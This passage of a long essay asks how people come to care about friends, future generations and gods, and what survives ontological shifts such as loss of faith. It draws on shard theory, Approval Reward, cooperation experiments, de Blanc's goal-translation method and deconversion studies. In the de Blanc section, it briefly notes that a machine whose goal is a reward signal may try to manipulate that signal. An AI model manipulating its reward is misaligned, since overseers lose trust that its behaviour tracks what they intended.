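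Turner thinks people are like the first child. On his website, TurnTrout, he considers why someone who values time with friends does not search for a plan that would trick her into rating it highly as time with friends. She can choose whether to search, so she considers what would happen if she did. She predicts that she would end up daydreaming alone. She rejects the search because she currently cares about her friends and that outcome does not include them. She would still use feelings and estimates to compare ordinary plans. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner distinguishes this from making a high rating the purpose of the plan.

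The argument assumes a good deal of self-knowledge. She must recognise that the plan works by fooling her, and predict her own future thoughts well enough to see where it leads. She must also judge the plan by her present values, since her future self would be delighted with the result. Turner says he is describing a reflective mind, one that can think about its own thinking, and he doubts that a mind without this ability could even consider such a search.

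In people, concern for friends probably develops before any wish to delude oneself about them, because a small child has friends long before she can imagine manipulating her own later judgement. But the argument cannot prove that she cares about her friends rather than her own feelings, since it assumes that her concern is already about her friends. Turner illustrates the alternative with Bill, who wants only to believe that he has diamonds and studies psychology to learn how to delude himself. Bill can predict his future thoughts, and he welcomes them.

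The experience machine is the closest thing to a test, because it openly offers people the chance to fool themselves for life. Most people refuse Nozick's original offer, as Turner would expect. But 42% of the Americans in Weijers's 2018 survey accepted a more carefully worded version. They had been told to consider only what was best for themselves, so their answers do not show that they would abandon their real friends. The answers do suggest that a large minority would not reject a plan just because they predicted it would deceive them.

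Turner concedes that someone who truly cares about a thing can still make mistakes about it. A correspondent suggested that the hard-working child might read some popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him work harder, and die. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said the child would at least not be seeking out the error. On TurnTrout, he adds that ordinary people consider so few plans that overestimating one is rarely disastrous.

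Turner finds motivated reasoning harder to set aside, because the error serves one of the person's own desires. In his example, a person's desire for luxury leads them to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how much the purchase would help the economy, so that it also appeals to their altruism. He expects a sufficiently intelligent mind to settle such conflicts by a bargain among its values. People have not reached that point, and they can deceive themselves without ever considering a plan to do so. Someone who finds reports of a famine painful may read slightly fewer of them each month. Each time, she only decides to read something else, so she never considers a plan to avoid the reports, which she might reject out of concern for the victims.

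## Future generations

People can read or avoid reports of a famine, but they can get no reports or responses from people who will live in 2200. A man who plants an oak wood at sixty will be dead before anyone picnics under the full-grown trees, so the picnickers' pleasure cannot have rewarded him for planting it. Whatever reward created or sustains his concern for them must reach him while he is alive. It might come from imagining the picnickers, from the good opinion of people he knows, or from acting on a principle he first learned to value among his family and neighbours.

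### Whoever lives then

Someone who cares about future generations can't easily say whom he cares about. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Any large policy changes when people meet and have children, so after a century or two it changes who exists. Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born if nobody had invented railways.

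Suppose a country uses up its resources, and people two centuries later have poorer lives as a result, though still lives worth living. If the country had conserved its resources, those people would never have existed. The policy therefore does not make any of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

The sum that let Ana care about eight billion people also doesn't work here, because it compares how happy the same person would be under each option. Suppose a village can protect its well or drain it. If it protects the well, Clara will live there in 2200 with a happiness of 8. If it drains the well, Clara will never exist, and David will live there with a happiness of 5. Each of them exists under only one option, so Ana's sum gives her no reason to protect the well. But if she gives weight to the happiness of whoever lives in the village in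 2200, protecting the well is better by 3.

In that case she cares about a role, which either Clara or David could fill. Parfit defended a principle of this kind for cases where the same number of people will live either way. When the numbers differ, the roles no longer match one to one, and he did not find a principle that satisfied him.

A learning brain could plausibly value a role. As with Tomás, Ana's care would come from a more general concern, here for people who live in the village, and would cover Clara or David equally well. But people may treat roles somewhat differently from individuals. In *No Harm Done?* (2022), Matthew Kopec and Justin Bruner had people divide money, and found that the participants behaved more selfishly when their choice also affected who would be there to receive it.

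### A pool for the next five

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested whether people would give up money for successors who could do nothing for them in return. They recruited Americans online in groups of five, which they called generations. The first generation received a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20, worth about a dollar. The pool refilled for the next generation only if the group took no more than 50 units in total. Otherwise, every later generation got only a basic fee. After each generation there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

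A fair share was therefore 10 units, and anyone who took only that much gave up about 50 cents. If every generation did this, together they could expect to take 50 / (1 − 0.8), or 250 units, compared with 100 if the first generation took everything. But a member of the first generation would receive none of the extra units.

When the members decided individually, 68% of them took 10 units or fewer, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only four had a full pool in that generation, two had one in the third, and none had one in the fourth.

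Hauser and colleagues then started another 20 pools and had each generation vote. Every member proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal, the middle one of the five. All 20 pools stayed full for as long as their games lasted. In four harsher versions, with a lower limit on use or a smaller chance that another generation would follow, voting still sustained 71% to 94% of the pools. Without voting, 6% of the pools were sustained, even under the original, easier conditions.

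Some simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. Without a vote, one greedy member is usually enough to empty the pool, so nearly everyone must hold back. With a vote, three of the five are enough. The proportion who chose restraint also rose from 68% to 88% when people voted. If each member takes either 10 units or 20, independently of the others, the chance that a pool survives one generation is as follows:

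| Share of people who choose restraint | All five must hold back | Three of five are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 14.5% | 80.9% |
| 88% | 52.8% | 98.6% |

Because the losses compound, a pool with an 80.9% chance of surviving each generation has only about a 4% chance of surviving fifteen, while a pool with a 98.6% chance per generation has about an 80% chance. So the voting rule could not have protected the pools for long without the change in behaviour. Voting also doesn't work if some people can ignore it. When only three members of each generation had to obey the vote and the other two took what they liked, 32% of the pools survived.

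In most games about shared resources, a selfish person will vote for restraint because she gains when everyone else holds back. Here she gains nothing from their restraint, so she should propose 20. For the pools to be full even with the rule, most people in nearly every group must have wanted to leave something behind.

Still, the votes are weaker evidence of care than the individual choices. If 88% of the others propose 10 units and the rest propose 20, one person's vote decides the outcome only about 7% of the time, when the other four split evenly. Voting for restraint then costs her 3 cents on average instead of 50. This arrangement will appeal to someone who cares about the next generation, because her vote costs her money only when it helps them, but also to someone who only wants to feel like a fair person, because she can expect to lose so little.

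A post on the blog Practical Ethics raised the question of whether voting had made more people feel responsible for the future or had only given confidence to those who already did. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) partly answer this in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*. They ran the game with 415 people, a limit of 40 units and a 70% chance of another generation. Groups left a full pool 16.7% of the time without voting and 87.5% of the time with it. When players knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50, the figures were 23.1% and 84.6%.

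The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the choices people made without a vote had been counted as votes. With a known limit, this raised the share of full pools from 19.1% to only 32.8%, whereas simulations based on real votes reached 90.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from people choosing differently when they voted. With the uncertain limit, the voting rule accounted for more of the improvement, raising the share from 8.1% to 55.8%, compared with 78.3% for real votes.

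Balmford and colleagues also asked the players what they expected the others to do. Players who expected restraint tended to show it themselves, which suggests that many people want to leave something for the future, but not if they think others will waste the sacrifice. If so, voting mostly reassured people who already cared that others would show restraint too.

The experiments show that modest care for unknown successors is common, and that a minority who lack it can undo everyone else's efforts unless a rule restrains them. But the successors in the game were other online workers, already alive and due to log in soon. Hauser's group also reported that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones scored higher on an index of sustainable energy policy. That index also counts secure and affordable energy, which benefits present voters.

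### Being remembered

Some psychologists think that people help future generations partly for their own sake. *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future* (Wade-Benzoni, 2006) predicted that people who had been thinking about death would be more generous to future generations than to needy people alive today, because a gift to the future does more to let the giver live on in some sense.

Wade-Benzoni and three colleagues tested the idea in *It's only a matter of time* (2012). People normally give less to those who will benefit later, but reminders of death reversed this tendency. Herbert, in *Legacy in Mind*, attributes the change to a hope of connecting with the people who will inherit the world. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*, Wade-Benzoni said that helping future generations could be a dramatic form of self-interest,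 which she called "immortality striving". These findings call for some caution because 21 laboratories in the Many Labs 4 project failed to reproduce a classic effect of death reminders on people's defence of their own culture.

*How Will I Be Remembered?* (Zaval, Markowitz and Weber, 2015) used a gentler prompt. Half of its 312 participants, Americans recruited online, began by writing a short essay about their legacy (Pacific Standard, *He Was a Fine Man—He Recycled*). The essay writers then showed more concern about climate change and more willingness to act on it. In an earlier pilot study, people with a stronger wish to leave a legacy had pledged more of a $10 bonus to an environmental charity (Association for Psychological Science, *Focusing on Lasting Legacy Prompts Environmental Action*).

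Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni report in *The Andrew Carnegie Effect* that people usually think of leaving things to relatives, but that a short exercise in reflecting on their legacy led them to assign more of their wealth to causes that benefit society.

It is unclear how much people would give up for future generations. Many of the measures are intentions, which cost nothing, and the pledges came out of a $10 windfall. In Hauser's game, nearly a third of the players would not give up 50 cents when they decided individually. In Balmford's version, taking a fair share meant giving up 60 cents, and only about half of the players without a vote did so. The two experiments took place years apart, so the larger amount may not explain the difference, but neither result suggests that most people would make large sacrifices.

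The motive is also ambiguous. The essay asked people how they wanted future generations to remember them, which invites them to imagine an admiring audience. The warnings that separated the two kinds of dog owner could also separate two kinds of donor. Suppose a woman is about to pay for a forest with her name on a plaque. A forester tells her that the trees will probably die within thirty years but the town will keep the plaque. If she cares about the people who would have walked there, she should look for another project. If he tells her instead that the trees will thrive but vandals will steal the plaque, she has no reason to change her plans. A donor who wants to be remembered would react the opposite way, though most real donors probably want both to be remembered and to help future people.

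### Approval in the imagination

Byrnes has a theory of how an imagined audience could motivate people. He proposes that the circuit behind Sympathy Reward also responds when another person is thinking about us. If someone we like or admire seems pleased with us, our brain produces a positive reward signal, and if they seem displeased, a negative one. Byrnes calls this signal Approval Reward. In *Social drives 2*, he argues that it accounts for much of people's desire for credit, fear of blame and willingness to follow social norms.

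The admirer can be absent. Imagining that a friend is impressed is much less rewarding than actually impressing her, but it is immediate and takes no effort. Byrnes suspects that some people do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When someone he admires compliments one of his blog posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it, and he thinks he is faintly imagining the other person enjoying each paragraph.

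This would explain how people can work towards a result they have never experienced. An 18-year-old who studies chemistry to become a doctor has never been rewarded for being a doctor. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes argues that someone saving for a car usually feels pleasure at once, long before she has the car, because she is proud of saving and tells her friends about it, or imagines telling them. Similarly, the man planting oaks does not need a reward signal from 2200 if he feels proud while he digs.

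What he comes to value would then depend on credit assignment. The reward may strengthen his concern for the picnickers if he is picturing them when he feels proud, or his wish for a plaque if he is picturing that instead. Byrnes makes a similar distinction about bringing a friend good news. In one theory, people do this to raise their standing with the friend. Byrnes thinks the friend's happiness itself seems good to them and the higher standing is incidental, though he admits that the two theories predict more or less the same behaviour.

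Approval Reward also suggests who will care about the distant future. It responds most strongly to people one likes or looks up to, so 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Concern for future generations should therefore spread through groups that admire it. Byrnes describes a similar case, "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Most people who heard of it assumed that the donor really wanted the money and status. Byrnes thinks the practice became more common because a community formed that admired it.

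Sympathy with imagined people is a simpler explanation, but it has a weakness when the people are far in the future. Someone upset by the thought of a friend suffering may help, or she may think about something else. A friend she ignores can call again, but people living in 2200 cannot correct her if she imagines that technology will have solved their problems. Byrnes thinks one reason people do not always look away from suffering is that they enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate, which is again Approval Reward.

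Or people may reason their way to concern for the future. Someone who believes that suffering matters whoever experiences it should, to be consistent, care about the suffering of people not yet born. This explanation fits best with non-identity, since people can apply a principle to whoever lives then without picturing them. But the reasoning has to start from something the person already cares about. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes suggests that people endorse moral principles because some thoughts feel good and others bad, and that these feelings come largely from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. If he is right, reasoning can extend care to new people, but the motivation still comes from those rewards.

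Principle, approval and imagination may all contribute to care for future generations. In *Perceived Responsibility, Legacy Motivation and Future Vividness*, Syropoulos, Markowitz and Shrum surveyed 1,211 people and found that a sense of responsibility to future generations, a wish to leave a legacy and a vivid sense of the future were each independently related to environmentally friendly behaviour. These factors correspond roughly to principle, approval and imagination. The survey was correlational, so it cannot show that any of them caused the behaviour.

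### When nobody will know

The three explanations make different predictions about secret gifts. Suppose a woman can leave money to people who will live in 2200 and is certain that nobody will ever find out. If she acts from sympathy, secrecy should make no difference, but the gift should depend on how vividly she pictures the people it will help. If she acts on a principle, neither secrecy nor vividness should matter much, and she should give more when the money will help more people. If she acts for approval, she should give less in secret.

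She might still give something, though. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where the fear does not immediately go away just because the person knows the spider cannot get out. Similarly, she may still feel that others would disapprove even when she knows that nobody will find out. He expects approval to have some effect on what people do in secret, though possibly a very small one.

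In experiments, people give less when they give in secret. In 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues let students share $10 with another student, a stranger, under a procedure that hid each choice even from the researchers. About two-thirds kept all the money, far more than in experiments where the researchers could see the choices. Two years later, Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman kept the secrecy but replaced the other student with the Red Cross, and the average gift rose from about a tenth of the money to about three tenths. Being seen evidently matters a great deal, but so does the recipient's need, even when giving is secret. Neither experiment involved future people. In Hauser's game, the players never met and 68% still left a fair share, but the researchers could see what each player took.

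Even a completely secret gift would not rule out Approval Reward, because people admire secret giving. The 12th-century philosopher Maimonides ranked charitable gifts, placing those in which giver and recipient do not know each other's identity near the top and those in which both do near the bottom. *Maimonides' ladder* (2019) notes that people today also distinguish between public and anonymous gifts. A secret donor can therefore enjoy imagining how impressed her friends would be if they knew. This makes the theory hard to refute with any single gift. A better test would be to follow donors for years after their friends had stopped admiring such gifts.

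Public statements of concern are even less informative, because saying that one cares about humanity's future takes almost no effort and often wins approval. The economist Timur Kuran calls misreporting one's wants under social pressure "preference falsification". If everyone in a group does this, the idea of the common good can lose its content. The common good depends on what the members want, but they all claim to want only the common good, and nobody mentions ordinary wishes for company, comfort or a free evening. Selection also distorts which statements are heard. People who write about duties to future generations for a living need salaries and readers, so those whose conclusions offend their employers are less likely to reach an audience.

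This argument is a good reason to distrust surveys, but it does not show that the concern is fake. If Approval Reward works as Byrnes supposes, a person who grows up among people who admire concern for the future can come to want good lives for future people, and will sometimes spend money on it. But her concern may then depend on those people, because Byrnes holds that desires fade once rewards stop supporting them. If she moves to a town where everyone laughs at talk of the year 2200, she should gradually stop imagining approval for her concern, and she may leave less money to future generations each time she revises her will.

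## Ghosts, gods and loss of faith

People can also care about beings that do not exist. Religions disagree about which gods exist, so at least some believers must have devoted their lives to gods who do not. Such a god cannot have supplied the rewards that led people to love him, so those rewards must have come from real events, such as singing with others in church, pleasing a parent or feeling calmer after a prayer. If a believer was thinking about her god at those moments, credit assignment could have strengthened her concern for the god's wishes along with her liking for singing.

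People's care for ghosts and gods is good evidence that reward can make them care about a latent variable, but it also shows that the variable need not correspond to anything in the world. A believer who concludes that her god does not exist goes through a harsher ontological shift than someone who learns quantum mechanics, and she may also stop caring about other things she valued for the god's sake.

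### Honest for the ancestors' sake

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy and would not settle for merely believing that they are. An AI that tries to help this person will make false predictions if it adopts their picture of the world. If it keeps its own, more accurate picture, which contains no ghosts, the person's wish has no definite meaning within that picture.

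Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, made the example harder because one could simply reply that if there are no ghosts, nobody needs to worry about their happiness. In his version, nearly everyone in a society tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and people cite the ghosts as their reason to be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. A woman there who learns that ghosts do not exist loses the stated reason for most of her morality.

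Demski notes that an AI might still be able to help the woman despite this. She is already disposed to react to the news in some way, and an AI that knew her well could predict her reaction and serve the values she would end up with. He therefore adds to the example that she does not trust her own reaction. She expects to settle into a new outlook eventually but has no confidence that it will be a good one. She would want to think hard, perhaps with help from a philosopher, before deciding how to live in a world without ghosts. An AI that acted on her first reaction would be mistaking her momentary confusion for her considered view.

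Turner replies that most people's values do not have this structure. In his account, the discovery sets one variable in her world model to false. The few shards that respond to ghosts stop influencing her, but the others still do. She still wants to protect her family, because that desire responds to her family, not to ghosts. He concedes that one could contrive a mind in which nearly every value depends on a single variable that will turn out to be false, but this does not worry him much.

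They disagree about whether the reasons people give for their values are what sustain those values. A commenter on Demski's argument observed that a man who burns incense for the ghosts may also do it to fit in with his neighbours, or because he likes incense. Since there are no ghosts, something else must explain the habit, and he may value part of that explanation for its own sake. Honesty probably works similarly. Children learn it from parents who punish lies and friends who stop trusting liars, and both will keep doing so after someone stops believing in ghosts. But Demski's believer sincerely thinks that she is honest for her ancestors' sake. If people act partly on their beliefs about their own motives, she may start to lie when she loses her faith, because she thinks her reason for honesty has gone.

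### Translating a goal

An agent has an ontological crisis, as de Blanc defined it in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), when it replaces its model of the world and its old goal has no clear meaning in the new one. He imagines a machine whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it can no longer tell which states of the world are good.

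Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the machine's goal in terms of its sensory inputs, as AIXI does, because these stay the same whatever theory the machine holds. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want particular changes in the world. Any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the machine may try to manipulate it.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. For each state *s* in the new model, a function φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state *j* in the old one. The value of the new state is then the average value of its old counterparts, weighted by those probabilities:

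*U*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> φ(*j* | *s*) · *U*<sub>old</sub>(*j*)

To choose φ, de Blanc uses each model to simulate the other. He translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with what the new model predicts directly. He does the same in the opposite direction and checks that the two models predict similar sensory inputs. He then chooses the φ with the smallest total mismatch.

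He tested this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A simple search program matched each new end with the corresponding old end, and the positions next to the ends with the old second and third positions. It matched the new middle position with the old second position with probability 0.503 and with the old third with probability 0.496. The agent therefore still walks to the right-hand end, as common sense would suggest. If its goal had been to stand in the second position, it would now value that position at 1 and the middle at about 0.5.

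De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also suits the corridor better than the ghosts, because φ has to match every new state with some mixture of old states, even when none fits. Suppose two states in the old model differ only in whether the ghosts are happy. If the new model has no ghosts, φ may have no basis for preferring either state, so every new state would count as an even mixture of the two. All actions would then score about the same on the happiness of ghosts, and ghosts would no longer affect the agent's decisions.

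When an agent stops believing in something it values, the harm depends on what else it values. Turner's diamond-seeking version of AIXI values only diamonds, so once its model of physics no longer contains atoms, it has no reason to prefer any action. A woman who values ghosts, her children and her garden would still have her children and garden to care about if she stopped believing in ghosts.

The physicists who still love their friends are a much easier case, and so are the children in Turner's other example, who still care about animals after learning that animals are made of cells. Quantum mechanics describes what friends are made of and does not imply that there are no friends. The friends also keep smiling and calling, so all the rewards that built the attachment continue.

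Some shifts lie between these extremes. Demski points out that people talk about depression as a single hidden cause of its symptoms, while many psychologists regard it as a set of problems that reinforce one another. Someone who wants to end depression can accept this view and still want the same people to feel better. An 18th-century philanthropist deciding whether to eat meat may ask if animals have souls. A modern reader who rejects the concept of a soul might still answer by assuming that he really wants to know whether animals can suffer, but the philanthropist might not agree that this is what he cares about.

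De Blanc ended by urging researchers to find out how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. Loss of religious faith is probably the best natural experiment available. Researchers can use it without deciding whether God exists, because they only need to know what a person believed before and after.

### What a lost belief takes with it

Some simple arithmetic shows what to look for. Suppose a woman believes that a god is watching her, and gives this a probability of *p*. The strength of one of her values, *S*, depends partly on the god and partly on other supports, such as habit, friendship and self-respect:

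*S* = *w*<sub>god</sub> · *p* + *w*<sub>other</sub>

For keeping promises, the god has a weight of 6 and the other supports 4. For prayer, the weights are 8 and 1. Over several years, her belief in the god falls from 0.95 to 0.02.

| Value | Weight on the god | Other supports | Strength when *p* = 0.95 | Strength when *p* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping promises | 6 | 4 | 9.7 | 4.12 |
| Prayer | 8 | 1 | 8.6 | 1.16 |

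After the believer loses her faith, her promise-keeping loses 58% of its strength and prayer loses 87%. Turner and Demski could both cite this result as support, because much of her honesty remains, as Turner expects, but more than half of it is gone, as Demski fears.

Her friends might not notice. If breaking a promise would gain her 3, she keeps the promise both before and after she loses her faith, since 4.12 is still more than 3. If it would gain her 6, she would have kept the promise as a believer but now breaks it. Research that offers people only small temptations could therefore miss a large loss.

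Many people who stop believing also stop going to church, which may matter as much. Suppose that 3 of the 4 points of other support for promise-keeping come from her congregation, whose members praise reliable people and gossip about the rest:

| Strength of promise-keeping | Still believes | No longer believes |
|---|---|---|
| Still belongs | 9.7 | 4.12 |
| No longer belongs | 6.7 | 1.12 |

A researcher who compared only the first and last of these people, 9.7 and 1.12, could not tell how much of the difference was due to the god and how much to the congregation.

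The weights can also change after she leaves. Under the learning rule from the smiling-friend example, a value grows when it brings more reward than a person expects. If grateful friends supplied much of the reward for keeping promises, that reward continues after she loses her faith. She now expects less reward than she gets, so the other supports should strengthen and her promise-keeping should partly recover. Prayer brings little reward outside the congregation, so it should keep fading. Former believers should therefore tend to keep the values that everyone around them rewards and gradually lose the ones that only fellow believers reward.

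### Religious residue

The psychologists Daryl Van Tongeren, Nathan DeWall and colleagues use the term "religious residue" for what remains of religion in people who have left it. In *Religious residue* (2021), they compared current believers, former believers and people who had never been religious. They first surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about a fifth of whom had once been religious. Young (2020), in *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past*, reports that in all three places current believers described themselves as the most helpful towards others, followed by former believers and then people who had never believed.

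People may flatter themselves on questionnaires, so the researchers measured behavior in a second sample of 1,626 people from the same countries. Participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children, and could volunteer 5 to 15 minutes for an extra survey. Former believers donated less than current believers but more than people who had never believed. But among those who agreed to the extra survey, current believers gave more time than both of the other groups.

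Young points out that the researchers had asked everyone about religion first. The question may have reminded current and former believers of what their religion taught about generosity, and so raised their donations. Van Tongeren thinks this unlikely because participants answered many other questions too. The reminder may not matter much here, because if it can still make a former believer more generous, something of the religion has survived, though it may have little influence when nobody asks about it.

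The third study used annual surveys of 31,604 people in New Zealand between 2009 and 2017. Religious people were about twice as likely to volunteer as non-religious people. Volunteers who lost their religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop when they lost it. Young objects that plenty of non-religious people volunteer, and that volunteering may be part of anyone's identity. Isolating the effect of losing faith would require comparing how often these volunteers stopped with how often volunteers who kept their faith stopped.

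A companion paper, *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021), examined five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In samples of 312 and 957 people, endorsement showed the same decline from current to former to never religious. In a third sample, 2,071 adolescents and young adults surveyed four times, the residue seemed to fade over time. *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done*, an article in The Conversation by two of the researchers, reports one exception to the pattern, which is that former believers endorsed fairness about as strongly as current believers. We would expect this from the learning rule, since people reward fairness both inside and outside churches.

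The apparent fading has another possible explanation. Among people of about the same age, those who left religion longest ago also left youngest. They had less time to absorb their religion's morals, so they might resemble people who were never religious even if nothing faded after they left.

The evidence on kindness is contradictory. The researchers also followed young Americans from adolescence to their mid-to-late twenties and asked about their values. Former believers cared more about security, conformity and tradition than people who had never been religious, but the two groups did not differ significantly on benevolence, meaning concern for the welfare of the people one deals with regularly. *Personality and values of deconverts* (Saroglou, Karim and Day, 2020) found nearly the reverse among 404 adults in Belgium, where former believers resembled lifelong nonbelievers in caring little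 about conservative values but were closer to believers on benevolence.

The two groups of former believers may have left different kinds of religion. The American residue was strongest in former evangelical Protestants, and smaller and less consistent in those from other traditions. An American who leaves a strict church at nineteen and a middle-aged Belgian who stops believing in a mostly secular country had different upbringings and receive different rewards afterwards. Whatever the explanation, it would be rash to conclude either that kindness in particular survives the loss of faith or that it doesn't.

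Some evidence also suggests that a religious upbringing has no lasting effect on generosity. In *Religious Pro-Sociality?*, 766 Spaniards played games with money, including one in which a player decides how much to give to someone else. People without a religion gave less than people with one. But the two groups of non-religious people that the researchers compared did not differ, and the researchers took this as evidence against the theory that parents pass their values on to their children. They suggested that recent events in a person's life may matter more than early education.

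What remains after a loss of faith is not always welcome. Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) point out in *To Hell With the Devil* that researchers had hardly studied whether the more negative features of religion linger too. A woman who no longer believes in hell may still feel uneasy when she swears in a church. This resembles Byrnes's example of the giant spider in a sealed box. In the formula, *p* has fallen almost to zero, but the reaction has not fallen with it. The formula is too simple, because some learned reactions do not depend on what a person would now say she believes.

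### Losing God and losing the church

All these comparisons group people by whether they call themselves religious, but people can stop calling themselves religious and still believe. Many of the people who supply the evidence on religious residue may therefore never have stopped believing in their god. Most Americans with no religious affiliation believe in God or some other higher power, according to Pew Research Center (2024), although very few of them go to services regularly.

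Heinz Streib and colleagues began studying deconversion, the leaving of a religious faith or community, in Germany and the United States in 2002. They gave questionnaires to 129 people who had left a religious group and to 1,067 members of the groups they had left, and interviewed 100 of the leavers at length. Bielefeld University's *Deconversion* describes four typical stories. Some people grew up in a religion and left it in their youth to be independent. Others joined a strict group as young adults and left, sometimes decades later, feeling deceived. Some found their church too vague and moved to a stricter one. Others were older people who had tried several traditions and were still looking.

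About 66% of the American leavers and 59% of the German ones joined no new organisation. Of these, 36% of the Americans and 59% of the Germans wanted to live without religion, while the rest practised in private or felt drawn to some other religious outlook. Multiplying these percentages gives about 24% of all the American leavers and 35% of all the German ones who had chosen a secular life. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the sample was small and not random. The researchers began with strict and fundamentalist groups and later added mainstream churches.

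Leaving a religion is not always final. Streib's team re-interviewed 53 people about ten years later and 39 of them again after another three years. The John Templeton Foundation's *Faith Journeys Are Fluid* reports that people in this research deconvert, convert and deconvert again. A researcher who measures a person's values only once, shortly after she leaves, may therefore be describing a temporary break from religion.

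The sociologist Philip Schwadel compared unaffiliated Americans who believe in God with other unaffiliated Americans. *New research shows God-believing ‘nones’ align closely with religious Americans* (Gayman, 2026) reports that the believers were far more likely to share the policy preferences of people who belong to a religion. Nautilus' *Does Belief in God, Not Political Party, Drive Conservatism?* adds that this was still true when Schwadel took political party into account. Believing in God therefore seems to matter more for policy opinions than belonging to a religion, although those who kept their belief may have been more conservative to begin with.

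Trust and cooperation seem to depend more on going to services than on other kinds of religious involvement. Aksoy and Wiertz (2024) used two long-running British surveys of about 26,000 and 80,000 people. They compared people with themselves at other times, which removes the effect of anything permanent about a person, such as a kind temperament or a strict childhood. When people attended services more often, they tended to become more trusting, and the other measures of involvement had weaker effects. The benefit appeared mainly among Anglicans and other Protestants. It was weaker and mostly not significant for Catholics and Hindus, and for Muslims attendance had a negative effect on how cooperative they seemed to interviewers. If belief in a watching god were the main support for good behaviour, attendance should not matter more than the other measures.

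Attendance also seems to protect belief. Hui, Lau and colleagues, in *Psychological Predictors of Chinese Christians' Church Attendance and Religious Steadfastness*, followed 932 Chinese Protestants, nearly all in Hong Kong, for about a year, during which 52 stopped calling themselves Christian. The odds of remaining Christian were about nine times as high for those who were attending church at the start as for those who weren't. For example, if a non-attender had a 20% chance of leaving, an otherwise similar attender would have about a 3% chance. The estimate is rough because only 52 people left, and people whose faith was already weak may have been less likely to attend.

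Researchers could learn more by measuring the different kinds of loss separately. The questionnaire in *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* has separate scores for doubts about God, withdrawal from the Church, moral criticism, a feeling of emptiness and changes in behaviour. But the researchers then add these scores to measure how far deconversion has gone, so a teenager who still prays but has quarrelled with her priest can get the same total as one who attends church every week without believing.

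### Who leaves, and why

Long before they leave a religion, people who deconvert differ from those who stay. In *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, Chen and Streib (2026) analysed data on 4,451 people, 502 of whom they surveyed more than once. Some measurements came from about eight years before deconversion and others from about eight years after. Leavers scored lower on every measure of religiosity before, during and after they left. Before leaving, they were also more open to new experiences, less extraverted and less satisfied with their relationships. The outcomes Chen and Streib single out are a greater liking for hard thinking and lower extraversion. They also measured generativity, which is concern for guiding and providing for the next generation, but it is not among the outcomes they single out.

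Belief also declines gradually. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) used eleven rounds of a Dutch survey of about 20,000 adults, 450 of whom left Christianity. Their belief and practice fell before, during and after they left. They also became slightly less agreeable, less conscientious and less open around that time, but their well-being did not change. Agreeableness includes kindness and consideration, so this is some evidence that care suffers, but the change was small, far short of the moral collapse one might predict for Demski's ancestor-worshippers.

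People who lose their faith slowly may keep their promises because they have time to develop other reasons for doing so. If someone's belief falls from 0.95 to 0.02 over ten years, her original reason weakens a little each year while she makes new friends and takes pride in being reliable. Demski's example is hardest when a whole society makes the discovery suddenly and at the same time, and studies of people who drift out of a church provide little evidence about that case.

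People's values often seem to change before they leave a religion. *Psychological changes during faith exit* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2018) followed 632 Chinese Protestants for three years, and 188 of them gave up their faith. From the start, the future leavers had beliefs and values more like those of nonbelievers than the people who stayed did. They cared less about conformity, tradition and benevolence, and more about independence, pleasure and power (Jarrett, 2018, *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?*). Afterwards, their personality and values changed in much the same way as those of people who stayed, apart from a few differences such as a greater taste for excitement. At first, about half of the leavers became less anxious and depressed, and about half became more so.

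This makes the residue studies harder to interpret. If people who care less about benevolence are more likely to leave, former believers will care less about it than current believers even if losing faith changes nobody. The stepwise difference from current to former to never religious people could therefore partly reflect who leaves. Circumstances also influence who loses faith. *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God* (Lang, Palíšek and Chvaja, 2026) examined young Americans. Petrova (2026), in *Financial security in childhood predicts a later loss of religious faith*, reports that those from financially secure homes were slightly more likely to lose their belief in God.

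Converting to a religion looks different from leaving one. Hui, Cheung and colleagues followed non-Christians for three years to see who converted, in *In search of the psychological antecedents and consequences of Christian conversion*. Hui told PsyPost that people's values change in important ways during conversion. A convert gains a congregation that rewards new values every week, whereas someone who leaves may have adopted her new values years earlier. Schwadel found that young Americans who became religious cared a great deal about security, but he could not tell whether their new religion had taught them this or had attracted people who already felt that way, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *‘Residue effect’*.

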